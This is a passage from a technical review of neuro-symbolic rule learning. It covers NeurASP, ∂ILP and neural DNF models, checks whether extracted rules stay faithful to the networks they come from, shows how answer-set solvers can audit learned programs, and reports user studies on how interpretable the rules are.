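Listing every reading that fits a label was long the bottleneck in NeurASP. Rader and Russo (2026), in *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching*, noticed that when the rules are fixed, the list depends only on the label. A set of 30,000 digit pairs has 19 different sums, so the solver runs 19 times instead of 30,000. They also replaced the loops that computed probabilities and gradients with operations on whole arrays.

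| Task | Original NeurASP | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Add two digits | 10 minutes | 27 seconds |
| Check whether five digits include a given one | 4.2 hours | 12 minutes |
| Add the values of two cards | 46 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Add the values of three cards | 3.9 days (estimated) | 2.1 hours |
| Add the values of four cards | over 100 days (estimated) | 17.9 hours |

In the card tasks, each of the 52 cards has its own value, and the network learns to recognise the cards from totals alone. It identified 98% of cards correctly when trained on pairs, 94% with three cards and 86% with four. The share of correct totals fell faster, from 97% to 83% and then 60%, because one misread card is usually enough to make a total wrong. With four cards, an average of 40,130 combinations fit each total, so the network can improve its result on a single example by moving towards any of many wrong readings.

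Rader and Russo also tried a version in which some cards share a value. For instance, the three of clubs and the two of spades both count as 6. With two cards, the network got 98% of the totals right but only 67% of the cards, an example of the wrong meanings that joint training can provably learn.

These tests used rules written by people. In a loop like NSIL's, the solver would have to list the readings again whenever the rules changed, though still only once per label. The faster version also doesn't speed up the search for rules, which accounted for NSIL's 16 hours.

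### What people still supply

All of these systems are given more than images and final labels. For NSIL, people specify the possible symbol values, which are ten digits in the arithmetic tasks and five elements in the Hitting Set task. They also divide the input so that each image contains exactly one symbol. The network has to learn which value each image shows, but not how many values there are.

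People choose the candidate relations too. For sums and products, the rule learner received addition, multiplication and operations for taking lists apart, along with eight rule templates. For the Hitting Set task, it received the limit of two elements and facts about which image belonged to which set. In E9P, "plus nine" was a ready-made relation, although NSIL still chose it correctly when "plus one" to "plus eight" were also available.

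The requirement that every label be reachable is also human input. It stops NSIL from choosing rules that give the same answer for everything, but it relies on the labels being right. The rule learner can't break this requirement in exchange for a penalty, as it can with the corrective examples. If a single pair of digits in the training data were mislabelled 25, NSIL would have to reject addition, because no two digits add up to 25.

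## Can rules be learned by gradient descent, and do they match the network they come from?

Gradient descent can learn logic rules, but the rules it prints do not always match the network that learned them. ILASP and FastLAS either include a rule or leave it out. A gradient-based learner gives each candidate rule, or each possible condition within a rule, a weight that can take any value, and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on the examples. This requires versions of "and" and "or" that accept values between true and false. After training, the learner rounds the weights by keeping the large ones and dropping the small ones, then prints what is left as rules.

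Rounding a network's rule weights to produce a logic program can change its decisions. Suppose a network for the card game has two candidate rules for when a player is beaten. Rule A, with a weight of 0.7, requires somebody to hold a higher card of player 1's suit. Rule B, with a weight of 0.3, requires somebody to hold a higher card of any suit. Player 1 leads the ten of hearts, player 2 holds the jack of hearts and player 4 holds the queen of spades. Only rule B applies to player 2, so the network gives "player 2 is beaten" a value of 0.3, which counts as false. If the learner prints every rule with a weight above 0.1, both rules appear, and in a logic program either one is enough. The printed program is readable, but it declares player 2 beaten when the network does not. A cut-off of 0.5 would work here, but it would print nothing if three rules shared the weight equally.

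### Differentiable ILP

Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, introduced ∂ILP, the system that most later gradient-based rule learners build on or react against. (The journal version appeared in 2018.)

For ∂ILP, a person writes a template that sets how many extra variables a rule may have and whether its body may use other learned predicates. ∂ILP then generates every rule that fits the template. Each rule has exactly two atoms in its body and contains no constants or `not`. Predicates take at most two arguments. Two rules define each learned predicate, and ∂ILP puts a weight on every possible pair of rules. Putting weights on single rules needs less memory but worked much worse.

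Every atom has a value between 0 and 1, and ∂ILP computes "and" by multiplication. For example, under the rule `r(X,Y) :- p(X,Z), q(Z,Y)`, if `p(a,b)` is 0.9 and `q(b,b)` is 0.8, then `r(a,b)` is 0.72. If several choices of Z work, ∂ILP uses the highest result. Evans and Grefenstette also tried taking the minimum instead of the product, but then the gradient flows only through the smaller value, and the results were worse. At each reasoning step, ∂ILP takes a weighted average of the conclusions of all the rule pairs. After a fixed number of steps, it compares the result with the label and adjusts the weights.

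From the numbers 0 to 10, ∂ILP learned a program for even numbers that is correct for numbers of any size:

```
even(X) :- zero(X).
even(X) :- even(Y), pred(Y,X).
pred(X,Y) :- succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y).
```

It invented `pred`, which means "two more than". On error-free tasks like this one, unless training got stuck, all the weight ended up on a single pair of rules for each predicate, so rounding changed nothing.

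Training can get stuck, however. In learning to recognise multiples of five, ∂ILP found a correct program from only 30% of its random starting points, even when given the relations "plus two" and "plus three". Evans and Grefenstette suggest running the system about 100 times and keeping the run with the lowest training error. Memory also limits ∂ILP, and they tested it only on problems with small training sets.

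∂ILP could still learn rules from images when it was connected to a network already trained to recognise handwritten digits. Its atoms have values between 0 and 1, so it can use uncertain predictions directly, whereas FFNSL keeps only the most likely symbol and a single penalty. But someone still had to label the digits to train the network.

### Networks shaped like rules

A second family builds the logical structure into the network. Any rule set without variables can be written in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is an "or" of "ands". A neural DNF model has one layer of nodes for the "ands" and another for the "or". Cingillioglu and Russo introduced the design in 2021 with pix2rule, which they tested on synthetic images with yes-or-no labels. *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* (Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo, 2023) extended it to tasks with many classes.

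Inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. A node with weights w₁ to wₙ computes

output = tanh(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + β)

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and a positive output counts as true. The offset β determines the kind of node:

- for "and", β = largest |w| − sum of all |w|
- for "or", β = sum of all |w| − largest |w|

Suppose an "and" node has three inputs, each with a weight of 2, so β is 2 − 6 = −4. If all the inputs are true, the total is 6 − 4 = 2, which is positive. If one is false, the total is 2 − 4 = −2, so the node behaves exactly like "and".

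An "and" node with unequal weights can be on even when one of its conditions is false. For example, if the weights are 4 and 1, β is −1. When the first input is true and the second false, the total is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so the node is on. In general, a false input can turn off an "and" node by itself only if its weight is more than half the largest weight. The same threshold applies to a true input turning on an "or" node by itself.

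Applying β at full strength from the start can prevent the model from learning anything, so training starts at a tenth of that strength and gradually increases it.

To get rules out of the trained model, Baugh and colleagues use four steps:

1. Pruning sets a weight to 0 if this hardly affects performance.
2. Fine-tuning trains the remaining weights a little more.
3. Thresholding changes every weight above a cut-off to 6 or −6 and every other weight to 0. The tanh of 6 is almost exactly 1, so the nodes now give clear yes-or-no answers.
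4. Extraction prints each "and" node as the body of a rule, with `not` in front of inputs whose weight is −6.

### Two hundred birds

For problems with exactly one correct class, Baugh and colleagues added a layer during training that accepts a class only if all the others are false. They call this version neural DNF-EO, for "exactly one", and tested it on up to 200 bird species. People had supplied the descriptions it used, such as "has a white crown", so the test involved no perception.

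The score in the table is the Jaccard index, which is 1 if the model predicts only the right species, ½ if it predicts the right one and one other, and 0 if it misses the right one.

| Species | FastLAS | Trained network | Rules extracted from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.636 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.632 |
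| 200 | ran out of memory | 1.000 | 0.225 |

With 200 species, the network still scored 0.948 after pruning and fine-tuning, so thresholding caused nearly all of the drop in score. The rules do not match this network well, whose own predictions were perfect.

The birds were also an unusually easy test. Baugh and colleagues explain in the appendix that they gave every bird of a species the same description, computed from the training data, even in the test set. They took this approach from an earlier study and call it an odd choice. The task was therefore to tell apart 200 fixed lists of attributes, and an ordinary decision tree also did it perfectly. The loss from thresholding is more striking because the data were so clean. Thresholding also caused a loss on artificial data that Baugh and colleagues generated from known rules without noise.

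FastLAS learned the shortest rules wherever it finished. With 200 species, it ran out of memory while building its reduced set of candidate rules.

FastLAS also failed on every version of a second task, identifying anomalies in space shuttle reports from the words they contain. A report can have several anomalies, so the "exactly one" constraint doesn't apply and the search space is far larger. FastLAS ran out of memory even with three possible anomalies and 59 words.

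The neural model did finish, but its results show that rules can match their network even when both perform poorly. With three anomalies, the network had an average F1 of 0.745 and its rules 0.754, so extraction did not lower the score. With 22, both scored 0.094, while an ordinary network of the same size reached 0.545. The neural DNF model had scored about 0.45 earlier in training but collapsed as β approached full strength, so the logical form reduced accuracy during training and left little to lose at extraction. A decision tree scored 0.865 with almost 12,000 branching points. Baugh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which is hard to reconcile with a high score on test data.

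### How one program went wrong

Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, adapted the design to choosing actions. In one task, an agent in a corridor with three doors could turn left or right, move forward or operate a door. One network turned the view ahead into true-or-false predicates, and the DNF layers used these to choose the action. Of 32 training runs, 26 learned to reach the end of the corridor. Baugh and colleagues extracted a working answer-set program from 25 of the 26, and each of these programs took the fewest possible steps.

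In the remaining run, thresholding made two actions true at once. The weights they published show why. Three conditions, numbered 7, 9 and 11, feed into action 3 with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. This is an "or" node, so β is 1.29 + 0.76 = 2.05. In the situation where the program failed, the values were as follows:

| | Trained network | After thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| Condition 7 | −0.51 | −1 |
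| Condition 9 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Condition 11 | −0.78 | −1 |
| β | 2.05 | 12 |
| Total for action 3 | −1.3 | 6 |

The total for the trained network is 1.29 × (−0.51) + 0.76 × 0.92 + 4.33 × (−0.78) + 2.05, or about −1.3, so action 3 is off. After thresholding, all three weights are 6 and the total is −6 + 6 − 6 + 12 = 6, so action 3 is on. The printed program has the same fault:

```
act(3) :- conj_7.
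act(3) :- conj_9.
act(3) :- conj_11.
```

Someone reading this would conclude that condition 9 is enough for action 3, but in the network it isn't, because condition 9's weight is far below half the largest weight. By the published weights, the network chooses action 3 if condition 11 holds or, by a very thin margin, if conditions 7 and 9 both hold. Two short rules could express this, but thresholding can't find them because it treats each weight separately. A higher cut-off that deleted conditions 7 and 9 would lose the second case.

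Two other tasks had smaller losses. In a simplified blackjack, where the extracted rules give each action a probability, the network won 42.2% of hands and the rules won 40.8%. The network's preferred move differed from a reference strategy in 20.7% of situations, and the rules' preferred move differed in 27.9%. Behaviour changed more than the win rate because many blackjack decisions hardly affect the odds. In a taxi game, Baugh and colleagues could not train the model directly, so they trained it to imitate an ordinary network. After thresholding, it failed to finish from an average of 3.3 of the 300 starting positions.

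Baugh and colleagues prove that once every weight has been thresholded to 6, −6 or 0, the network and its answer-set program always agree. The program therefore matches the thresholded network, even when it doesn't match the trained network. The translation also works in reverse, so a person can edit the rules and put them back into the network.

### Newer systems

Several systems from 2026 try to remove the templates, the symbol labels or the training for each new task.

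γILP learns rules with variables from images without labels for the symbols. As Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, describe it, a pre-trained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and γILP groups similar images into clusters, which serve as symbols. It trains the clusters and the rule weights together. On relations between handwritten digits, such as "successor", it learned complete definitions of "odd", "even", "less than" and "predecessor". It didn't find complete rules for multiples of three or five within the time limit, because these need four and six variables. GPT-5, a language model that newer ones have since replaced, learned complete rules for all six.

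Gao and colleagues also tested γILP on pictures of coloured shapes, using 30 for training and 30 for testing. It recognised "contains something red" and "contains a triangle" with 100% accuracy. Accuracy was 75% on a harder pattern, which combines a pair of matching shapes in one colour with another pair in different colours. These results are the best of ten runs on a very small test set, so typical performance is probably lower.

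The rules for these pictures contain unnamed predicates, which a language model names from sample images of the clusters. For the harder pattern, it described one predicate as two triangles of different colours and another as two circles of different colours. Gao and colleagues merged these into a final rule about any two objects of the same shape and different colours. That rule also covers squares, which appear in neither learned rule, and it leaves out the pair that shares a colour. Naming and merging can therefore change a rule's meaning after it has been extracted from the weights.

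*ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) does not use templates. For each predicate, it learns one weight for including the predicate in a rule, one for including it with "not", and one for leaving it out. With 20 predicates, these three options give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible rule bodies.

ANDRE also replaces multiplication, which gives long rules scores that are too low. If ten conditions each have a value of 0.9, their product is only 0.35, although every condition is probably true. ANDRE instead takes a weighted average in which low values count far more than high ones, so the result is close to the minimum. It is 0.9 for these ten conditions and, if the weighting is steep, just above 0.2 for two conditions with values of 0.9 and 0.2. Unlike a true minimum, the average sends some training signal to every condition, but a very steep weighting can make training unstable. Sharifi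 and colleagues report that ANDRE copes with moderate numbers of wrong labels and recovers correct rules much more reliably than earlier gradient-based systems.

*A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (Phua, 2026) presents the Neural Rule Inducer, which was trained on randomly generated logical formulas and needs no training on the task at hand. It describes each condition by 18 statistics instead of its name, such as how often the condition is true in positive and in negative examples. Conditions called "fever" and "gene 12 is active" therefore get the same description if their statistics match. Since two conditions can have the same statistics but hold in different examples, another part of the network processes the examples one by one. The network then proposes several combinations of conditions joined by "and" at once and keeps those whose weight is at least 0.5. The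 rules have no variables, and they aren't guaranteed to be correct or as short as possible.

Phua also tried keeping only the proposals that best separated positive from negative examples. This recovered the exact rule more often on artificial data but did not raise accuracy on real data.

*XLOG* uses search to choose the rules and gradient descent to train a network for one predicate that the rules use, such as the closeness predicate in its video tests. It turns the rules into a circuit that computes the exact probability of a conclusion, such as "these two are meeting", and sends the error in that conclusion back to the network, without ever giving it a correct distance. In the simpler of the two video tests, using the trained network instead of the fixed geometric test did not reduce accuracy on new data.

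XLOG also directly measures how much rounding reduces performance. On records of 3,548 meetings between ships, weighted rules scored 0.065 higher on F1 than the best result from keeping or dropping each rule. The weighted rules are harder to read because a person must know how much each one counts to predict the outcome.

### Rules taken from an ordinary network

All these systems prepare for rule extraction before or during training. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) instead takes an ordinary trained network and writes an answer-set program to describe it. The paper demonstrates this on a network for "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has four nodes in its first hidden layer and two in its second.

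xDNN(ASP) runs the training examples through the network and records the value of every hidden node. A decision-tree program called C5.0 then looks for a way to predict the output from the last hidden layer. Here a single comparison is enough: if the first node's value is at most −0.372, the output is 0, and otherwise it is 1. Next, xDNN(ASP) uses C5.0 again to predict from the layer below whether that comparison will hold, and continues down to the inputs.

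The top rule is short, but a person can't interpret "node 0 of layer 2 is at most −0.372" without tracing it through the rules for every lower layer. Each comparison needs its own set of rules, and those rules bring in further comparisons, so the program tends to grow with the network. A neural DNF model has only two layers to write out, and pruning makes them smaller.

In exchange, xDNN(ASP) can describe a network that wasn't designed for extraction, and it leaves that network's accuracy unchanged. Trieu and Son report that the extracted programs predicted well on two artificial datasets. Following the hidden layers also reveals more than imitating the outputs would, such as which nodes matter little and could be removed. But the match is exact only in the ideal case. C5.0 split at −0.372 because that was the highest value among the training examples with output 0, while the lowest value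 with output 1 was −0.231. None of the four possible inputs produces a value between those two. In a larger network, new inputs could, and the tree's answer for them might not match the network's.

### Search and gradient descent compared

ILASP is clearly the most expressive of these systems. It can learn recursion, choice rules and constraints, while neural DNF models learn rules without variables unless someone first lists every combination of objects as a separate input. ∂ILP can learn recursive rules and invent predicates but can't use `not`. FastLAS is closer to neural DNF models, since it can't learn recursive rules either.

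Gradient descent can handle larger problems than search, but only with some designs. The neural DNF model trained without difficulty on 200 species, where FastLAS ran out of memory. ∂ILP, however, uses so much memory that it was tested only on tasks smaller than many that search handles easily. A network that trains successfully may also yield useless rules, as happened with the 200 species.

Unlike ILASP and FastLAS, gradient descent does not guarantee a lowest-scoring hypothesis. It may return different rules from different starting points, some of them wrong or needlessly long. But it always returns something, whereas a search that runs out of memory may return nothing.

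Rules learned by search are faithful from symbols to decision, because a solver runs the printed rules. With gradient descent, faithfulness depends on which network the owner runs. The thresholded network makes the same decisions as its program, and Baugh and colleagues found it much faster than a logic solver, but it may be less accurate than the original network. If the owner keeps the original for its accuracy and shows people the extracted rules, somebody has to measure how often the two disagree. Comparing their accuracy isn't enough, because two systems with the same score can make different mistakes.

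NeuralFastLAS avoids part of the problem because it uses a solver, not a threshold, to choose the final rules. The solver compares whole rule sets, so it can keep two conditions together where thresholding would separate them. But the list of candidates must be small enough to search, and FastLAS failed to meet that requirement with 200 species.

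## What can an auditor find by reading the learned rules?

An auditor who reads learned rules can spot a fault if it contradicts something they already know. A false rule about facts they don't know looks the same as a true one, and a missing rule leaves nothing to read. A solver can find some faults that readers miss, but someone has to specify what to check for.

Cunnington and colleagues published programs that FFNSL learned when every example contained shifted images, next to programs it learned from ordinary images. Misread symbols led to the faults in the rules, but an auditor would see only the rules. The researchers did not test human readers, so the order of the faults below, from easiest to hardest to find, is based on what a reader would have to know.

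### Four faulty programs

The correct Sudoku program labels a grid invalid if the same digit appears twice in a row, column or block. From rotated digits on 4×4 grids, FastLAS learned these rules instead, shown with simpler variable names:

```
invalid :- block(A,B), block(C,B), block(D,B),
           neq(A,C), neq(A,D), neq(C,D).
invalid :- col(A,K), col(C,K), block(A,B), not block(C,B).
invalid :- row(A,R), row(C,R), block(A,B), not block(C,B).
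```

None of the rules refers to a digit, which is reason enough to reject the program. An auditor can also tell from the second rule that the program labels every grid invalid. The rule applies if two cells share a column but lie in different blocks, and every column of a 4×4 grid passes through two blocks.

If the second rule always applies, the other two only add length, and FastLAS should have left them out. The likely explanation is that the language bias declares these variables as cells and defines a cell as a square that contains a digit. The rules may therefore have applied only to filled squares during learning, a condition missing from the printed text. An auditor needs the background knowledge and the language bias as well as the rules, and should check that the printed text is what the system runs.

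With the Batman deck, ILASP learned this card program in one run:

```
winner(X) :- player(X), not p1(X).
p1(V1) :- player(V1), player(V2), rank_higher(V2,V1).
```

In this program, the highest card wins whatever its suit. The rule would make sense in another game, and it gives the right winner for the example trick, where player 2's jack is the highest card. Only a reader who knows that players must follow suit would notice the fault. The faulty program scores better than the correct one on the researchers' own measure of interpretability because it is shorter.

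The crop programs are harder to judge. The first rule below comes from the correct program and the second from the faulty one. A yield of 0 means poor, 1 means moderate and 2 means strong.

```
yield(0) :- disease(bacterial_spot), location(18).
yield(1) :- location(7), disease(bacterial_spot).
```

Nothing in the text shows which rule is false. Knowing about farming could even mislead the reader, because the yields in this task are synthetic and need not make agricultural sense. The faulty program predicts a strong yield for plants with powdery mildew at location 7, which looks suspicious, but the correct program predicts a strong yield for any plant with leaf scorch.

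The faulty program for indoor scenes has 46 rules, while the correct one has 67, one for each scene. Some of the 46 also appear in the correct program, such as the rule that a shoe shop is a store, but the rule for classrooms is missing. A reader could check every line, find nothing wrong, and not notice that the system has no answer for a classroom.

### Questions for the solver

An auditor can use a solver to search for inputs that the rules handle badly. They write a few lines that generate possible inputs, then add a constraint that keeps only the inputs on which the rules show a suspected fault. Each answer set the solver returns is an example of the fault. If it finds none, the fault can't occur on any input that those lines generate.

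For the indoor scenes, two lines find the inputs without a label:

```
1 {image(S) : scene(S)} 1.
:- label(L).
```

The first line picks one of the 67 scenes, all of which the auditor has to list as `scene` facts. The second line rules out every scene that receives a label. With one scene per rule, the faulty program leaves 21 answer sets, one for each missing scene.

In the card game, every trick should have exactly one winner:

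```
1 {card(P,R,S) : rank(R), suit(S)} 1 :- player(P).
:- card(P,R,S), card(Q,R,S), P < Q.
:- #count {P : winner(P)} = 1.
```

The first two lines deal each player a card and prevent the same card from appearing twice. The third discards every deal with exactly one winner. The correct program leaves no answer sets, which proves that it produces exactly one winner in each of the roughly 6.5 million possible deals. The faulty program produces two winners if, for example, two players hold kings and nobody holds an ace, because neither king outranks the other. The auditor can find this fault without knowing that suits matter.

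If the background knowledge already forbids giving an input two labels, as it does for crop yields, the auditor has to remove that constraint before searching for inputs with two labels. Otherwise, the program has no answer set when two crop rules disagree, so the search would find nothing.

An auditor reading the rules can easily miss conflicts between them. In an example from *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025), one rule gives the label 1 if the salary is above 0 and the size is 140. Another gives the label 0 if the size is above 120 and the weight is below 85. Each looks fine alone, but they give different labels to a case with a salary above 0, a size of 140 and a weight of 80.

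*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) reports similar checks on eight hand-written rules that give verdicts on responses. No two rules with different verdicts could apply to the same case, but 476 of 5,120 possible cases matched no rule. These counts do not show how often unmatched cases occur in practice.

If the auditor knows that the winner must have followed suit, they can state this requirement and search for a violation. These two lines replace the last line of the card query:

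```
bad :- winner(P), suit(1,S), not suit(P,S).
:- not bad.
```

With the faulty program, one answer set is the example trick with player 4's eight of spades changed to the queen. Player 4 wins that trick without playing a heart.

A search for rules that never fire can help with the crop program. The data place two of the 38 combinations of species and health at each of the 19 locations. If the auditor has these as `grown` facts, the following lines test the bacterial spot rule for location 7:

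```
1 {pick(L,S,D) : grown(L,S,D)} 1.
location(L) :- pick(L,S,D).
disease(D) :- pick(L,S,D).
:- not location(7).
:- not disease(bacterial_spot).
```

If there is no answer set, the rule can fire only when the network misreads a plant. This appears to happen at location 7 in the published rules. The correct program has a rule for healthy plants there, while the faulty one has rules for bacterial spot and powdery mildew. Each location has only two combinations, so at least one of those diseases probably does not occur there. To check this, an auditor needs accurate records of what grows where, which the rules do not contain.

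An auditor may also want to trace one decision. For the correct card program and the original trick, it is enough to copy the bodies of the two `p1` rules and label them:

```
fired(suit_rule,V1) :- suit(1,V2), suit(V1,V3), V2 != V3.
fired(rank_rule,V1) :- suit(1,V3), suit(V2,V3), rank_higher(V2,V1).
#show fired/2.
```

The output lists players 3 and 4 under both rules and player 1 under the rank rule only. Player 2 appears under neither rule and therefore wins. *Model Explanation via Support Graphs* (2023) describes a small answer-set program that keeps this kind of record for a whole rule set.

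*A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming* (Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz, 2020) presents xclingo, which turns such traces into readable text. People write the wording in the program's comments, so an ordinary solver can still run the program. However, xclingo does not explain why an atom is false, according to a comparison in *Explanations for Answer Set Programming* (2023). This is a serious gap for the card game, where player 2 wins because `p1(2)` is false. The 2023 paper introduces xASP2, which explains both true and false atoms and took a few seconds in the paper's test cases.

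### What does `p1` mean?

`p1` is an invented predicate, one that the learner defined without being told what it should mean. The card game's templates allow `p1` to mean either "beaten" or "the winner", so a reader who works out its meaning in one learned program can't assume it will be the same in the next.

Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, illustrate the problem with a family tree:

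```
grandparent(X,Z) :- inv(X,Y), inv(Y,Z).
inv(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
inv(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
```

Most readers will quickly see that `inv` means "parent", but working out what a placeholder name means in a large program on a specialised subject may require an expert. Placeholder names also make debugging harder. Gentili and colleagues asked language models to suggest names and found the results promising on a few hand-written rules.

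A good name can also hide a fault. "Beaten" would be a natural name for `p1` in both card programs, although one of them ignores suits. A reader who trusts the name may not look at the definition. It is safer for the auditor to write their own definition of `beaten` and add these lines to the two that deal the cards:

```
differs :- p1(P), not beaten(P).
differs :- beaten(P), not p1(P).
:- not differs.
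```

Any answer set is a deal in which the two definitions disagree. If there are none, the auditor can safely rename the predicate.

Reading the rules can be impractical when a program has many invented predicates. One of the blackjack programs that Baugh and colleagues extracted from a neural DNF-MT model has 37 rules that define predicates such as `conj_3`, and 201 more that give the probabilities of taking another card or stopping. Each published example of those 201 rules lists all 37 predicates as true or false. A person can follow any one of these rules but is unlikely to understand the whole strategy.

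### Correcting a rule

Suppose that an auditor wants to repair the faulty card program. The obvious step is to add the rule that it lacks:

```
p1(V1) :- player(V1), suit(1,V2), suit(V1,V3), V2 != V3.
```

This fixes some tricks and breaks others. In the trick with the queen of spades, the new rule correctly eliminates player 4. But the old rule still counts player 2 as beaten, because the queen outranks the jack, so now nobody wins. The auditor would find this problem with the query for deals without exactly one winner. To fix it, the auditor also has to restrict the old rule to cards of player 1's suit.

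Editing one rule can change the results of others. In the example, neither version of the repair touches the `winner` rule, but both change who wins, because that rule depends on `not p1(X)`. After an edit, the auditor should therefore repeat all the solver queries, not only those that test the edited rule, and run the program on recorded cases, including ones it handled correctly before. *Unit Testing in ASP Revisited* (Amendola, Berei and colleagues, 2024) presents a language for writing such tests inside an answer-set program. An ordinary solver ignores the tests and a separate tool runs them, so they can stay in the program for the next edit.

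The whole system also needs retesting on images. If a false rule compensates for the network's consistent misreading, as in the black rot example, correcting the rule without fixing the network would make the predictions worse.

The best evidence that hand-editing can work comes from Baugh and colleagues, who changed their three-door corridor task in two ways after the agent had learned it. In one version, the agent had to stop in front of the goal at the end of the corridor and operate it like a door. In the other, it had to step onto the goal before operating it. An ordinary neural network trained on the original task failed at both.

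The researchers edited the extracted rules by hand and ended up with four short rules for the first version. The agent turns right if `a_5` and `a_8` hold, and it moves forward if `a_2` holds and `a_1` does not. It operates whatever is in front of it if `a_3` holds, or if `a_1` and `a_12` hold and `a_3` does not.

The edited programs completed both new tasks in the fewest possible steps, 8 and 9, without retraining. So did the neural models that the researchers made by translating the edited programs back into weights.

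This was a small test. The corridor had a fixed layout, so a successful run checks the program in at most nine situations, and the editors had also built the system. Predicates such as `a_1` come from a network, and an editor has to know what they respond to before changing a rule that uses them. Baugh and colleagues used a solver to find a short definition of each predicate in terms of the squares the agent sees, but other definitions may fit equally well. The translation back into weights covers only the rules, not these invented predicates, so if `a_1` responds to the wrong thing, editing its definition would not change the network.

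### Comparing rules with expert knowledge

In medicine, experts could compare learned rules with a large body of existing knowledge. *LearnAD* (Andrews, Ahmadi-Abhari and colleagues, 2025) learned rules for recognising Alzheimer's disease from the brain scans of 152 patients and 152 healthy people, matched by age and sex. Standard software turned each person's scans into a network of 84 brain regions, with a number for the strength of each connection. In the most accurate version, a decision tree picked the three most useful connections, and FastLAS then learned rules about their strength.

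| Method | Accuracy | Atoms in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| LearnAD | 65.7% | 23 |
| Decision tree | 58.6% | 251 |
| Support vector machine | 66.4% | not given |
| Graph neural network | 68.9% | not given |
| Random forest | 69.9% | 797 |

Guessing would be right half the time, so none of these methods is close to being a reliable diagnostic test. LearnAD's rules are much shorter than the alternatives, but they score about four percentage points lower than the random forest.

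One of the rules predicts Alzheimer's if the connection between the left temporal pole and the left hippocampus has a strength of at most 6, on the scale used for learning. The hippocampus is important for forming memories and shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, so a weak connection there is a plausible sign of the disease. Another rule predicts the disease if the same connection has a strength between 13 and 14. It is hard to see why that narrow range should indicate disease when slightly weaker connections do not. Andrews and colleagues suggest that the separate ranges may reflect different subtypes of the disease, but they may equally reflect a handful of patients in a small dataset. A neurologist reading the rule could question the range immediately, which would be much harder with a random forest.

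The printed rules also include a threshold of at most 5 for the same connection, which is redundant given the threshold of 6. Such overlaps are unsurprising because LearnAD splits the patients into three groups, learns rules for each separately, and then combines the rules.

Andrews and colleagues compared the rules with published research themselves and do not report a review by clinicians. They found support for two connections. The connection to the left hippocampus appeared in the rules in every repetition of the experiment, and one between two regions on the right side of the brain appeared in about 80%. Each repetition used 90% of the same 304 people, so this consistency is weaker evidence than results from new patients would be. The published research supports the choice of connections, which the decision tree had made before FastLAS began, but not the thresholds that FastLAS learned.

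Comparing the rules with expert judgement can also expose the experts' mistakes. *Bridging Deep Learning and Logic Programming for Explainability through ILP* (Dreossi, 2025) describes a system that combines hand-written rules for Italian law with rules that ILASP learns from about a hundred past cases. One difficult question is whether a street theft counts as aggravated theft or robbery, which depends partly on whether the thief used violence. Dreossi reports that the system revealed inconsistencies in earlier cases, but does not say how many or whether lawyers agreed.

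## Do people perform better when shown learned rules?

Seeing learned rules sometimes improves people's performance and sometimes worsens it. In controlled experiments, people did much better when shown a short, correct rule that they had been unable to work out from examples, but they did worse when shown a longer rule that was also correct.

### What an atom count leaves out

Cunnington and colleagues compared the interpretability of FFNSL and its baselines by counting atoms, and did not test any readers. For the random forest, they counted only the atoms in the first tree, which makes the forest look simpler than it is. For each neural network, they counted the atoms in a decision tree that imitated it. One network scored about as well as FFNSL on this measure because it predicted the same winner for most tricks, so a very small tree could imitate it.

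The count also misses much of what makes a program hard to read. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), 78 cognitive science students read four short programs in Prolog, a logic programming language they had studied. Each program defined a family relation under the uninformative name `p`. The students answered seven questions about each program, such as whether `p` held between two people in a family tree. Every student saw two programs with an invented predicate, `p1`, that meant "parent", and two without it. The scores below are averages over both versions.

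| Relation | Atoms without `p1` | Atoms with `p1` | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6 | 7 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 12 | 7 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 32 | 8 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 10 | 9 | 4.2 |

"Ancestor" was by far the hardest, although its program is short. It is recursive, so a reader has to apply the definition again for each generation. Only 32 students worked out what it meant, and wrong answers were often too general, such as "related". All students saw the programs in the same order, so practice may have raised the great-grandparent score and tiredness may have lowered the score on the last program.

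Students who read programs with the familiar names `father` and `mother` also understood them better than students who read the same programs with `q1` and `q2`, although both versions have the same number of atoms. Students who named a relation correctly answered more questions about it. For "ancestor", they averaged 5.75, compared with 3.08 for those who named it wrongly. But asking students to think of a name before answering did not help, so a correct name may be a sign of understanding rather than its cause.

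The invented predicate shortened the great-grandparent program from 32 atoms to 8, but the benefit was uncertain even there. Students who worked with unfamiliar names and had not been asked to name the relation first scored about 1.6 points higher with the predicate. The p-value was 0.09, so a difference at least this large would occur about 9% of the time if the predicate had no effect. Researchers usually require less than 5%.

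Whether the rules depend on one another also matters. Muggleton and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec that compared independent rules with an ordered list, in which a rule applies only if no earlier rule does. People described a class three times as accurately from the independent rules as from the ordered list.

### A rule that students could not find themselves

In 1988 the machine-learning researcher Donald Michie proposed a demanding test for a learning system. To be "ultra-strong", it has to teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying the training data alone. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned this into a formula:

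explanatory effect = accuracy of people who saw an explanation based on the learned rules − accuracy of people who saw only the examples

Both groups are tested on new cases. A positive result means that the explanation helped, and a negative one means that it did harm.

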